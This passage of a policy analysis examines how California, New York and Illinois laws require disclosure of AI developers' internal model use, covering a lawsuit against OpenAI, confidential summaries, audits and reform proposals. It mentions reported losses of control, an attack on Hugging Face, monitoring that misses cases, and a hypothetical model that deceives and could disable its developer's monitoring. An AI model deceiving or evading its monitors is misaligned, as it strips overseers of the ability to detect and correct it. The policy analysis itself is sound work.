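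He also alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but the state would have to connect the assurances to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and address the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law is not limited to risks on that scale.

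The older laws also offer more remedies than SB 53, whose penalty clause provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and restore money that others lost. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to customers, but an order to change OpenAI's practices probably matters more.

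The nuisance claim directly addresses testing, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer. The state argues that unsafe experiments force everyone with a connected computer to pay for protection against them. At the press conference, Bonta said, "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If a court accepts the state's argument, a developer could be liable for how it runs an internal test even if it has filed every document SB 53 requires.

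#### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour. His complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents and the state has not sued them over those. But it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed warning signs before the attack or withheld information afterwards.

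The case is at an early stage, and no ruling has been reported. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the case proceeds, the state could request OpenAI's internal-use summaries in discovery, and a dispute over sealing them might give the public its first evidence of what they contain.

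## Why do critics say confidential summaries are not enough, and what is the reply?

Critics have had to judge California's internal-use summaries mostly by the law that requires them, because the summaries are secret. They argue that developers control what goes into a summary, that nobody checks it, and that OES could do little with it. Defenders reply that companies will tell a regulator more if rivals and hackers can't read what they submit, and that light reporting requirements suit a technology that changes quickly.

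### Three gaps in four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper set out the criticism systematically in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. They compared the wording of the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53. For each set of rules, they looked at when the duties begin, what happens when a model changes, and what the regulator can find out. Their findings therefore concern what a developer could avoid under the rules, and they had no evidence yet of any developer doing so.

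Critics trace the gaps to an assumption inherited from product safety law, that a company develops a product before selling it and the danger begins with the sale. A model that does a company's daily work while helping to build its own successor doesn't fit that sequence.

| | Unclear scope | Models that keep changing | What the regulator can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably covers most internal models, but nobody has tested this | The developer judges whether a change is material | For purely internal models, it mainly gets a high-level framework |
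| SB 53 | Covers internal use, but doesn't define "extensively" | Summaries every three months by default; the developer decides which changes matter in between | It gets summaries without the underlying data, and has no register of developers |
| RAISE Act | Same wording, but limited to models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, except that large developers must register |
| Federal bill | Covers developers, but has no means of enforcement until they release a model | Yearly updates to Congress | It can demand code, data and weights, but must know whom to ask |

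#### Unclear scope

The federal bill has the clearest gap. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal programme and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. But the ban that enforces the programme applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A company that kept its model in-house could therefore refuse to take part without consequence.

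Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the California and New York laws is that neither defines what it means to use a model "extensively". This matters less for the summaries than they suggest. The word comes from the clause about reviewing safeguards before wide internal use, while the duty to send summaries covers any assessment of risk from "internal use". A developer therefore can't avoid sending a summary by calling its use limited, though it can still dispute what counts as internal use.

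Their two findings on the EU are hard to reconcile. They follow Pistillo's view that using a model internally usually counts as placing it on the market, which would bring it under the rules. Yet they also assume that regulators won't have a Model Report for internal models, because the report is due only when a model reaches the market. If Pistillo is right, the AI Office should get a report on most of these models; if not, more of them fall outside the rules than the two findings acknowledge. Recital 97's exception for "purely internal processes" suggests that he is wrong about at least some models.

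#### Assessments that go out of date

A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable because customers build products on it. But inside the company, engineers can retrain the model on the company's code, connect it to other models, or split it into variants that develop separately.

Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January. Staff fine-tune it every day in February and give it new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system, although no single change was large enough to count under the company's own criteria. SB 53 requires a framework to describe when a modified model needs new disclosures, but it lets the developer set the criteria. The EU's Code ties new assessments to real changes, such as extra tools or more computing power. Kwon and Casper think this deals with the problem more directly, though the developer still judges whether a change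 is material.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defends California's approach, arguing that yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports together form "a continuous feedback loop" rather than a single compliance check. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that California and New York require the most frequent reports of the four regimes, but think quarterly reports may be only "periodic snapshots of moving targets". A feedback loop also needs someone to respond, and SB 53 doesn't require OES to reply to the summaries or even read them.

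The content of the summaries seems to be a bigger problem than their frequency. A report every three months could keep up reasonably well with changes in internal use if it listed each new permission and model variant since the previous report. But SB 53 requires only a summary of assessments, so a developer that made no assessment in February does not have to report changes from that month.

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, raises nearly the opposite concern in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It broadly supports SB 53 but objects that companies must file quarterly even when nothing has changed, which could produce "bureaucratic sludge" that hides real risks. This objection probably overstates the duty, since a company with no new assessment may have nothing new to summarise. But the worry about routine paperwork is reasonable because the law doesn't specify what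 a useful summary would contain.

#### What regulators can't find out

A regulator may need to know how powerful a model is and what it does to establish that a law applies, but may have no right to demand that information until it has established this. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

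The problem is worst under the federal bill, which would give officials strong powers but require companies to act only when asked. New York partly solves it by requiring large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. The register identifies companies but not their internal models.

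Kwon and Casper criticize California for having no register of the companies its rules cover. This is probably a minor weakness, because very few companies have both the computing power and the $500 million in revenue needed to be covered, and those that do must publish frameworks on their websites. OES would find it harder to tell whether a company that sent two summaries this year should have sent three than to identify which companies are covered.

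### Developers choose what to assess

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a paper in November 2025 against adopting SB 53 as a national standard. The group called the law a good first step for transparency but complained that it sets no minimum standard. It argued that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from declaring, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", or from dropping a commitment it regrets by publishing a new policy. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

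Later events partly support the group's argument. xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026, and OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases". Both companies used the freedom that the group had described, though neither announced that it would do nothing.

Defenders can reply that a framework has to do more than state a policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads SB 53 as requiring a company to explain why it believes its assessments and safeguards are adequate before it uses a model extensively. That explanation would be public, and a company that did nothing would have trouble writing it.

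There is also a good argument against fixed standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, by April 2026 Anthropic's recent models had become too capable for its tests of AI research ability. If a law passed in 2025 had required those tests, developers would now be running them with little benefit.

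This reply works fairly well for frameworks, which the public can read and criticise, but badly for confidential summaries. A developer could publish a demanding framework, carry out a shallow assessment, and still look careful to everyone except OES. Signatories of the EU's Code have less freedom because the Code sets the minimum list of risks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation cited New York's RAISE Act as a better model. The version the legislature passed would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York enacted the law in December 2025, and a month later Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. New York's law is therefore not a test of whether a stricter approach to internal use would work better.

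### Should the public see the summaries?

Outside researchers can't find mistakes in a confidential summary because they can't read it. The experts Newsom convened in 2024 made a similar point about developers' knowledge of risk in general. In a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted this information to reach "policymakers and external experts", and compared withholding it to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking and cancer.

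*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. Confidentiality was one of the late changes, although the legislative record doesn't show who asked for it. Outside readers can also catch omissions, as the Midas Project did when it noticed that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's system cards.

The arguments for confidentiality vary in strength.

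#### Security

The best reason for secrecy is that disclosure could help an attacker, and Kwon and Casper explain this well even though they are critics. An internal model may be more capable than anything on sale, so thieves and foreign governments have good reason to target it. Competing companies are also tempted to neglect expensive protections that slow down work, such as computers isolated from the internet. An accurate description of these gaps would be very useful to a thief.

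The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the security argument in their September 2025 letter to legislators. They cited advice from Newsom's experts that companies should disclose concrete vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can fix them. But the experts began the same passage by writing that companies can publish general details about risks "without undermining security". The full passage supports publishing a general version of each summary and withholding the specifics, which is roughly what the July version of SB 53 would have allowed.

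#### Trade secrets

Kwon and Casper accept that developers have spent heavily on their models and on methods for building and testing them, and that competitors could benefit from a leak. The exemption from public records requests blocks one way for information to leak, but it can't prevent a break-in at OES.

However, Kwon and Casper note that other high-stakes industries already let regulators check commercial secrets without making them public. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep details of their methods from competitors, but a much weaker one to keep them from OES.

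#### Candour

A company may admit more in private than in public. It might tell OES that its monitoring misses a third of test cases, but hesitate to show that figure to customers, plaintiffs and attackers. It may also search less thoroughly for problems if it must publish what it finds, as Charnock and colleagues warned.

It is plausible that confidentiality makes developers more candid, but nobody can test this while the summaries stay secret. SB 53 also requires little detail in return for confidentiality, since one vague paragraph receives the same protection as a full list of failures. Anthropic has publicly admitted errors in its own safety processes, so publication does not rule out all candour.

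#### Competition

Charnock and colleagues worry that disclosure could speed up rivals' research, which is another reason for secrecy. A company that found it was falling behind might also cut its testing short.

Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for disclosure. In its letter supporting SB 53, it warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives "to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to keep up with rivals. This is compatible with the competition argument for confidentiality because the two concern different information. Rivals react to news of capabilities, but they learn little about how far ahead a company is from a description of who reviews its model's code changes. Competition is therefore a stronger reason to withhold test scores and computing budgets than to withhold an account of safeguards.

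#### Burden

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has complained about differences between states. For example, California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's bill allowed 72 hours. California counts a risk as catastrophic above 50 casualties, while the equivalent category in New York's bill required at least 100. A company operating in both states would have to check each incident against two definitions and two deadlines.

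The summaries are less of a problem because the two states' duties are so similar that a company could probably send much the same text to both. The trade groups' letter also called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error", though that amount is the maximum. It asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which is a fair request when a summary arrives a week late.

These arguments justify keeping much of each summary from the public, though probably not all of it. They don't justify leaving the summaries unchecked, since OES could check whether a summary is true without publishing it.

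### Nobody has to verify a summary

SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that it provides no systematic way to check whether they keep them. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It cites Newsom's own experts, who concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification.

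Relying on confidential summaries is a particularly serious problem for internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives the summaries but not the test data, methods or incident logs behind them, so it has to accept the company's description. Independent auditors could have checked that description, but the Legislature dropped the audit requirement from the bill.

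A summary can be wrong even if the company is honest. Anthropic had to correct its public account of a test of its training monitors, and a similar mistake in a short confidential summary could easily go uncorrected.

Defenders have two replies. One is the Carnegie Endowment's case for "trust but verify", in which Ziosi and her co-authors present SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Officials may entrench bad rules if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and uses their disclosures to inform later rules.

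This strategy makes sense, but the law's text provides for little verification. It doesn't expressly let OES inspect a company, question its engineers or demand the data behind a summary. The Attorney General has broader investigative powers, but he used them against OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack became public. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

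Employees are the other safeguard. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says the law significantly increases the number of safety problems that staff can report to the authorities, including unreported incidents and materially false statements. Engineers outside the safety team can instead rely on California's general whistleblower law, since a misleading summary would violate SB 53. The trade groups made a similar point in their letter when they argued that AI companies didn't need special whistleblower rules.

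Whistleblowing is the main substitute for verifying the summaries, but secrecy weakens it, because an employee must know what a summary says to report that it is false. Suppose an engineer at Northmere, the invented developer from the earlier timeline, knows that its monitoring often fails. If only the company's lawyers and a few safety staff have read the summary, the engineer may never learn that Northmere told OES the monitoring was reliable.

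Outside testers are in a worse position because SB 53's protection excludes contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this leaves out auditors and red-teamers, who attack a company's systems to find weaknesses.

### Can OES act on what it reads?

The Governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give OES two positions and $618,000 a year to set up the channels for incident reports and summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million to implement SB 53.

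The final amounts may differ because the committee's staff recommended leaving the requests open. According to the agenda, the Legislature's cost estimates for SB 53 also left out OES's costs because of the late amendments. Legislators therefore moved the assessments into a confidential channel without an official estimate of its operating cost.

If five companies each filed every three months, OES would receive 20 summaries a year, and two people may be enough to read them. Testing the claims in them would take longer. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, so one similar exercise at each of five companies would take about 15 weeks of a specialist's time. A state agency might manage that, but Rein could do it because Anthropic gave him access. Lack of access may limit OES more than its small staff does.

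OES also has to find people with the right skills. It helps that Michael Chen, who contributed to Ziosi's Carnegie report, has moved there, but another contributor has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

More staff wouldn't give OES the power to act on an alarming report. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 provides no emergency powers and doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even a substantial one that the company itself has found. Suppose Northmere reports, truthfully and on time, that its internal model could probably disable the company's monitoring and that engineers will keep using the model. If Northmere promised in its framework only to assess such risks, it has broken no promise. The Attorney General then has no obvious case under SB 53, and the law doesn't let OES order the company to stop.

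The Attorney General might still sue under an older law, as he did with OpenAI. But he would need to learn about the danger, and OES has no express authority to send him the summary. The clause Kwon and Casper cite to suggest otherwise doesn't cover the summaries.

This restriction also undermines the best defence of the law. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 is valuable because it produces evidence that can guide later policy. The Reason Foundation thinks the summaries will be worthwhile only if OES analyses them and shares what it learns. If OES can't show legislators the summaries, they may write the next law without seeing that evidence.

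California has already begun to consider requirements that go beyond disclosure. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Governor Newsom had ordered new safety rules in response to the summer's incidents, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. In November, the governor announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

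## Which legal changes would make internal use more visible?

New York and Illinois have enacted laws that will require more internal-use summaries from January 2027, but officials there will keep them confidential, as California officials do. Under these laws, the public will mainly gain a yearly audit report in Illinois, which will not appear before 2028. Some proposals would go further. Anthropic's policy framework and a California bill introduced in December would both require developers to publish regular reports and have outsiders check them.

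### What New York and Illinois will require

New York and Illinois both copied most of California's SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of critical safety incidents. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

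| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Apparently 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives them | OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency |
| Schedules other than every three months | The developer informs OES | The office must agree | The developer informs the agency, which may also have to agree |
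| Can officials pass summaries to other agencies? | No express power | Yes | No express power, though the Attorney General's staff may have access |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| First yearly report by officials | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

#### New York

California and New York require developers' frameworks to cover the same topics, including catastrophic risk from internal use, but the wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's law requires it to describe how it approaches each one. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the required frameworks identical,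 but OpenAI's statement that it assesses internal models "in some cases" might be harder to defend in New York.

The larger changes concern the confidential summaries. A developer can report once a year only if the office agrees. The office may also send summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General where appropriate. If Northmere, the invented developer from the California timeline, told New York that its monitoring missed a third of test cases, the Attorney General, who could sue, might learn about it before anything went wrong.

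New York's office can make rules and could plausibly use that power to specify what a summary must contain. Large developers will pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares, so its budget should depend less on what legislators set aside.

The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request because the law exempts them. The exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries, but a court would probably treat the mismatch as a drafting error. The office's yearly report is more promising because it must include anonymised information about incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could publish the number of summaries it received, or describe common weaknesses in monitoring, if it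 protected trade secrets and security.

#### Illinois

An annual audit distinguishes the Illinois law. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with section 10. That section requires the developer to have a framework that covers internal use and to send internal-use summaries. The auditor would therefore have to check whether the developer sent the required summaries. In California, nobody outside OES and the companies can establish this.

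The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

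The audit checks compliance, so it may reveal little about the danger itself. If Northmere promised in its framework only to review internal use once a year, and did so, the auditor could report full compliance even if the review was shallow. The developer may also restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. These limits protect secrets but could make it hard to study thousands of monitoring logs.

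According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The clause on internal-use summaries has no later start date, so developers will probably have to start sending them in 2027.

Neither state's law would have more clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack than California's did. Both set shorter deadlines, but these apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition of a reportable incident.

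### California's new verifiers and auditors

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that provide for independent reviewers to check developers' claims, but apparently neither requires developers to use them. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

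California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, appears to concern the auditor registry.

A developer could hire a certified organisation to examine an internal model and the company's assessment of it. The findings would go to the developer, and the public would see them only if the developer published them or another law required it. The executive order supports this reading, because it calls for advice on whether to *require* large frontier developers to host verifiers in their laboratories. It also calls for advice on independent verification of the risk assessments that companies "are required to file". The internal-use summaries best fit that description among SB 53's documents.

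If the Legislature adopted that idea, OES would receive a summary that an outsider had already checked against the evidence. Officials would no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone, though the public still would not see the summary.

### What companies and experts have proposed

#### OpenAI: monitoring before release

A month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, it proposed requiring companies to monitor new models during development, including training and evaluation. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, the monitoring would look for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

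The proposal would settle whether the law covers a model still in a test environment. It would also make ignorance a weaker excuse, since a company that missed an escape might have broken the monitoring rule. But monitoring produces internal records. Unless the Legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, companies would not have to tell OES about many of the problems they found, or tell the public about any of them.

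#### Anthropic: public reports and outside reviews

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. Under this plan, covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Each report would discuss every model the developer offers to outsiders and "any substantially riskier" model it deploys internally, and would assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

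The plan addresses several limits of SB 53:

- It treats automated AI research as a risk to assess in its own right, where it could make biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks worse.
- It covers a developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, even one with little revenue because it keeps its best models to itself.
- An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the company's most capable models, then publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate.
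- A system card would have to explain how internal as well as external use changes the company's earlier risk assessment.

Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. This standard is far more demanding than SB 53's requirement to send OES a summary.

However, the word "substantially" leaves room for judgement, so a company could leave out an internal model that it considered only slightly riskier than its public one. The plan would also still make a loss of control reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, although it drops that requirement for stolen model weights. Anthropic already publishes risk reports under its voluntary policy, so the plan's risk-reporting requirements would change less for Anthropic than for its competitors.

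#### Carnegie: choices within the existing law

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by lead author Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, including Ziosi, focuses on how to implement SB 53 well. It identifies early choices that will shape California's approach for years, such as which companies the rules should cover, how much detail frameworks should contain and how officials should sort information about incidents.

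More detailed frameworks would give the public a better account of how companies assess internal use, and they would not require a new law. Better sorting of incident reports would help officials notice a pattern across several small failures. But OES has limited power to make rules, so developers could treat much of its guidance as advice. The report also recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, a form of internal use that might leave few visible signs in a released product.

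### What California may do next

#### The November recommendations

On 18 November, California officials, advised by four outside experts, responded to Newsom's executive order by recommending that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. If a verifier had to test a model before staff could use it widely, someone outside the company would know about the model months before release.

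The officials also want wider incident reporting, power to order an emergency shutdown, and transparency about automated AI research. The Governor of California calls recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, potentially dangerous and recommends a power to cap it. To enforce a cap, officials would need regular figures on how developers use models to build other models. It is unclear from the announcement whether the public would see those figures or the test results.

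Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

#### The first bills

Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, the opening day of California's new legislative session. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor. The bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they devote to safety and to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

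The public would therefore get figures that no current law requires companies to disclose. A jump in the share of computing power used to advance capabilities could show that a company had changed its priorities, but it would not show what the company's models were doing or who checked their work.

The bill also restricts internal use directly. Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models, and OES would review the length of the wait every three months. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) gives a different account, in which OES could delay "internal deployment" only after certain findings. An automatic wait would require companies to record when each new model became available to staff, whereas under a discretionary power OES might learn about a model only after its use had begun.

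Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, proposed a temporary pause on developing self-improving AI and a separate requirement for continuous oversight by outside evaluators. The oversight requirement may be the Assure Act, which Washenko (2026) describes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. That bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Auditors inside a company could compare its account of internal use with what staff do. Others would learn only as much as the auditors had to report to them.

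US Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill in September that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). The government could hardly enforce such a ban without information about internal use, though the ban itself is not a disclosure rule.

### How one proposal would change the Northmere timeline

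The table shows Northmere's duties under SB 53 with those from Anthropic's proposal added. In this example, Northmere discovers on 5 May that its new model has deceived the company's monitoring. The table assumes that the proposal is already in force, that Northmere published its last risk report on 1 October 2025, and that the new model is substantially riskier than the company's public models.

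| Date | Under SB 53 now | What Anthropic's proposal would add | Who would see the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January: staff use begins | Nothing new for the public | Nothing | Nobody |
| 1 April | OES receives an internal-use summary | A risk report that covers the new model | Everyone, with redactions |
| After 1 April, with no fixed deadline | Nothing | An evaluator's review of the risk report | Everyone |
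| 20 May | OES receives the incident report | A similar report to the responsible agency, if that isn't OES | Officials |
| 20 June: release | A transparency report | An account of the model's observed behaviour and of how its use changes the earlier risk assessment | Everyone |
| 1 October | OES receives another summary | The next risk report | Everyone, with redactions |

The public would learn about the model 81 days after staff began using it, instead of 161. An evaluator could also test the claim that monitoring worked, perhaps before the deception occurred. After the incident, an honest summary of the model's observed behaviour in June would almost certainly have to mention the deception, though Northmere might redact the technique.

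Whether the public gets earlier warning depends heavily on when reports are due. If Northmere had published its last report on 1 January, the next would not be due until 1 July, 11 days after release. The public would then get a fuller document in June but no earlier warning. A report triggered by the start of wide internal use, as Charnock and colleagues propose for significant changes, would provide that warning regardless of the reporting calendar.

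Anthropic's proposal would make the biggest difference if Northmere cancelled the release. SB 53 would then require no public document about the model, but the proposal would keep the model in the risk reports for as long as staff used it and it remained substantially riskier than the public models.

### Objections to going further

Cost is the main complaint about OpenAI's request. Darren Kimura, a technology executive cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warned that competitors may lack the systems and resources to absorb the cost. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that OpenAI can afford could therefore protect its lead. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting the duty to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but a developer just above the threshold would still bear a much larger burden relative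 to its size than OpenAI would.

Audits depend on finding qualified, independent auditors. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist and warns that companies may choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Illinois bans financial interests but lets the developer choose its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Becker has said the cost of evaluation under his bill is still unknown.

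Letting more outsiders into a laboratory also adds people who could leak a model or its training methods. Anthropic would require evaluators to have security that matches their access. The risk of leaks is a reason to choose evaluators carefully, but it hardly justifies keeping them all out, since the developer already trusts many employees with the same systems.

AEI objects that technology changes faster than prescriptive rules do, and this objection also covers caps and baseline standards. Quarterly revision by OES would help if OES had the staff to do it well. The monthly reports could also be falsely reassuring, because a company that uses a model to improve both its monitoring and its next product could label much of the computing power "safety". Verifiers would need a common definition of "safety" before they could compare companies.

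### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws on frontier AI by passing a statute that overrides them. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, but its opposition doesn't by itself repeal them. In November, Newsom's office was still criticising the federal government for not creating meaningful federal oversight of AI.

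Lawyers disagree about how much of a problem the state laws cause. Levi and colleagues see a growing "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard. For internal-use summaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate, because a developer could send much the same text to all three states. The patchwork argument will be stronger if California adopts computing caps that no other state has.

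How federal pre-emption would affect disclosure of internal use depends on what replaced the state rules. A law that barred states from regulating frontier developers without replacing their rules would end the summaries and cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Developers would still report to the EU's AI Office, but those reports may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

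Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's recommendations or treat them as a minimum. Anthropic opposes federal pre-emption of state law unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Even then, it would limit pre-emption to the functions that Congress takes over, including "closely related reporting obligations". Even this limited pre-emption could replace California's three-monthly summaries to officials with public reports every six months, so the public would learn more but officials might receive information less often.

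A federal rule could also weaken a state law without pre-empting it. All three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting if state officials designate it. In California and New York, the developer would still have to send internal-use summaries. The engrossed Illinois text is broader, because a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The federal rule would have to include comparable audits but not internal-use summaries, so a developer could argue that it no longer had to send them to Illinois.
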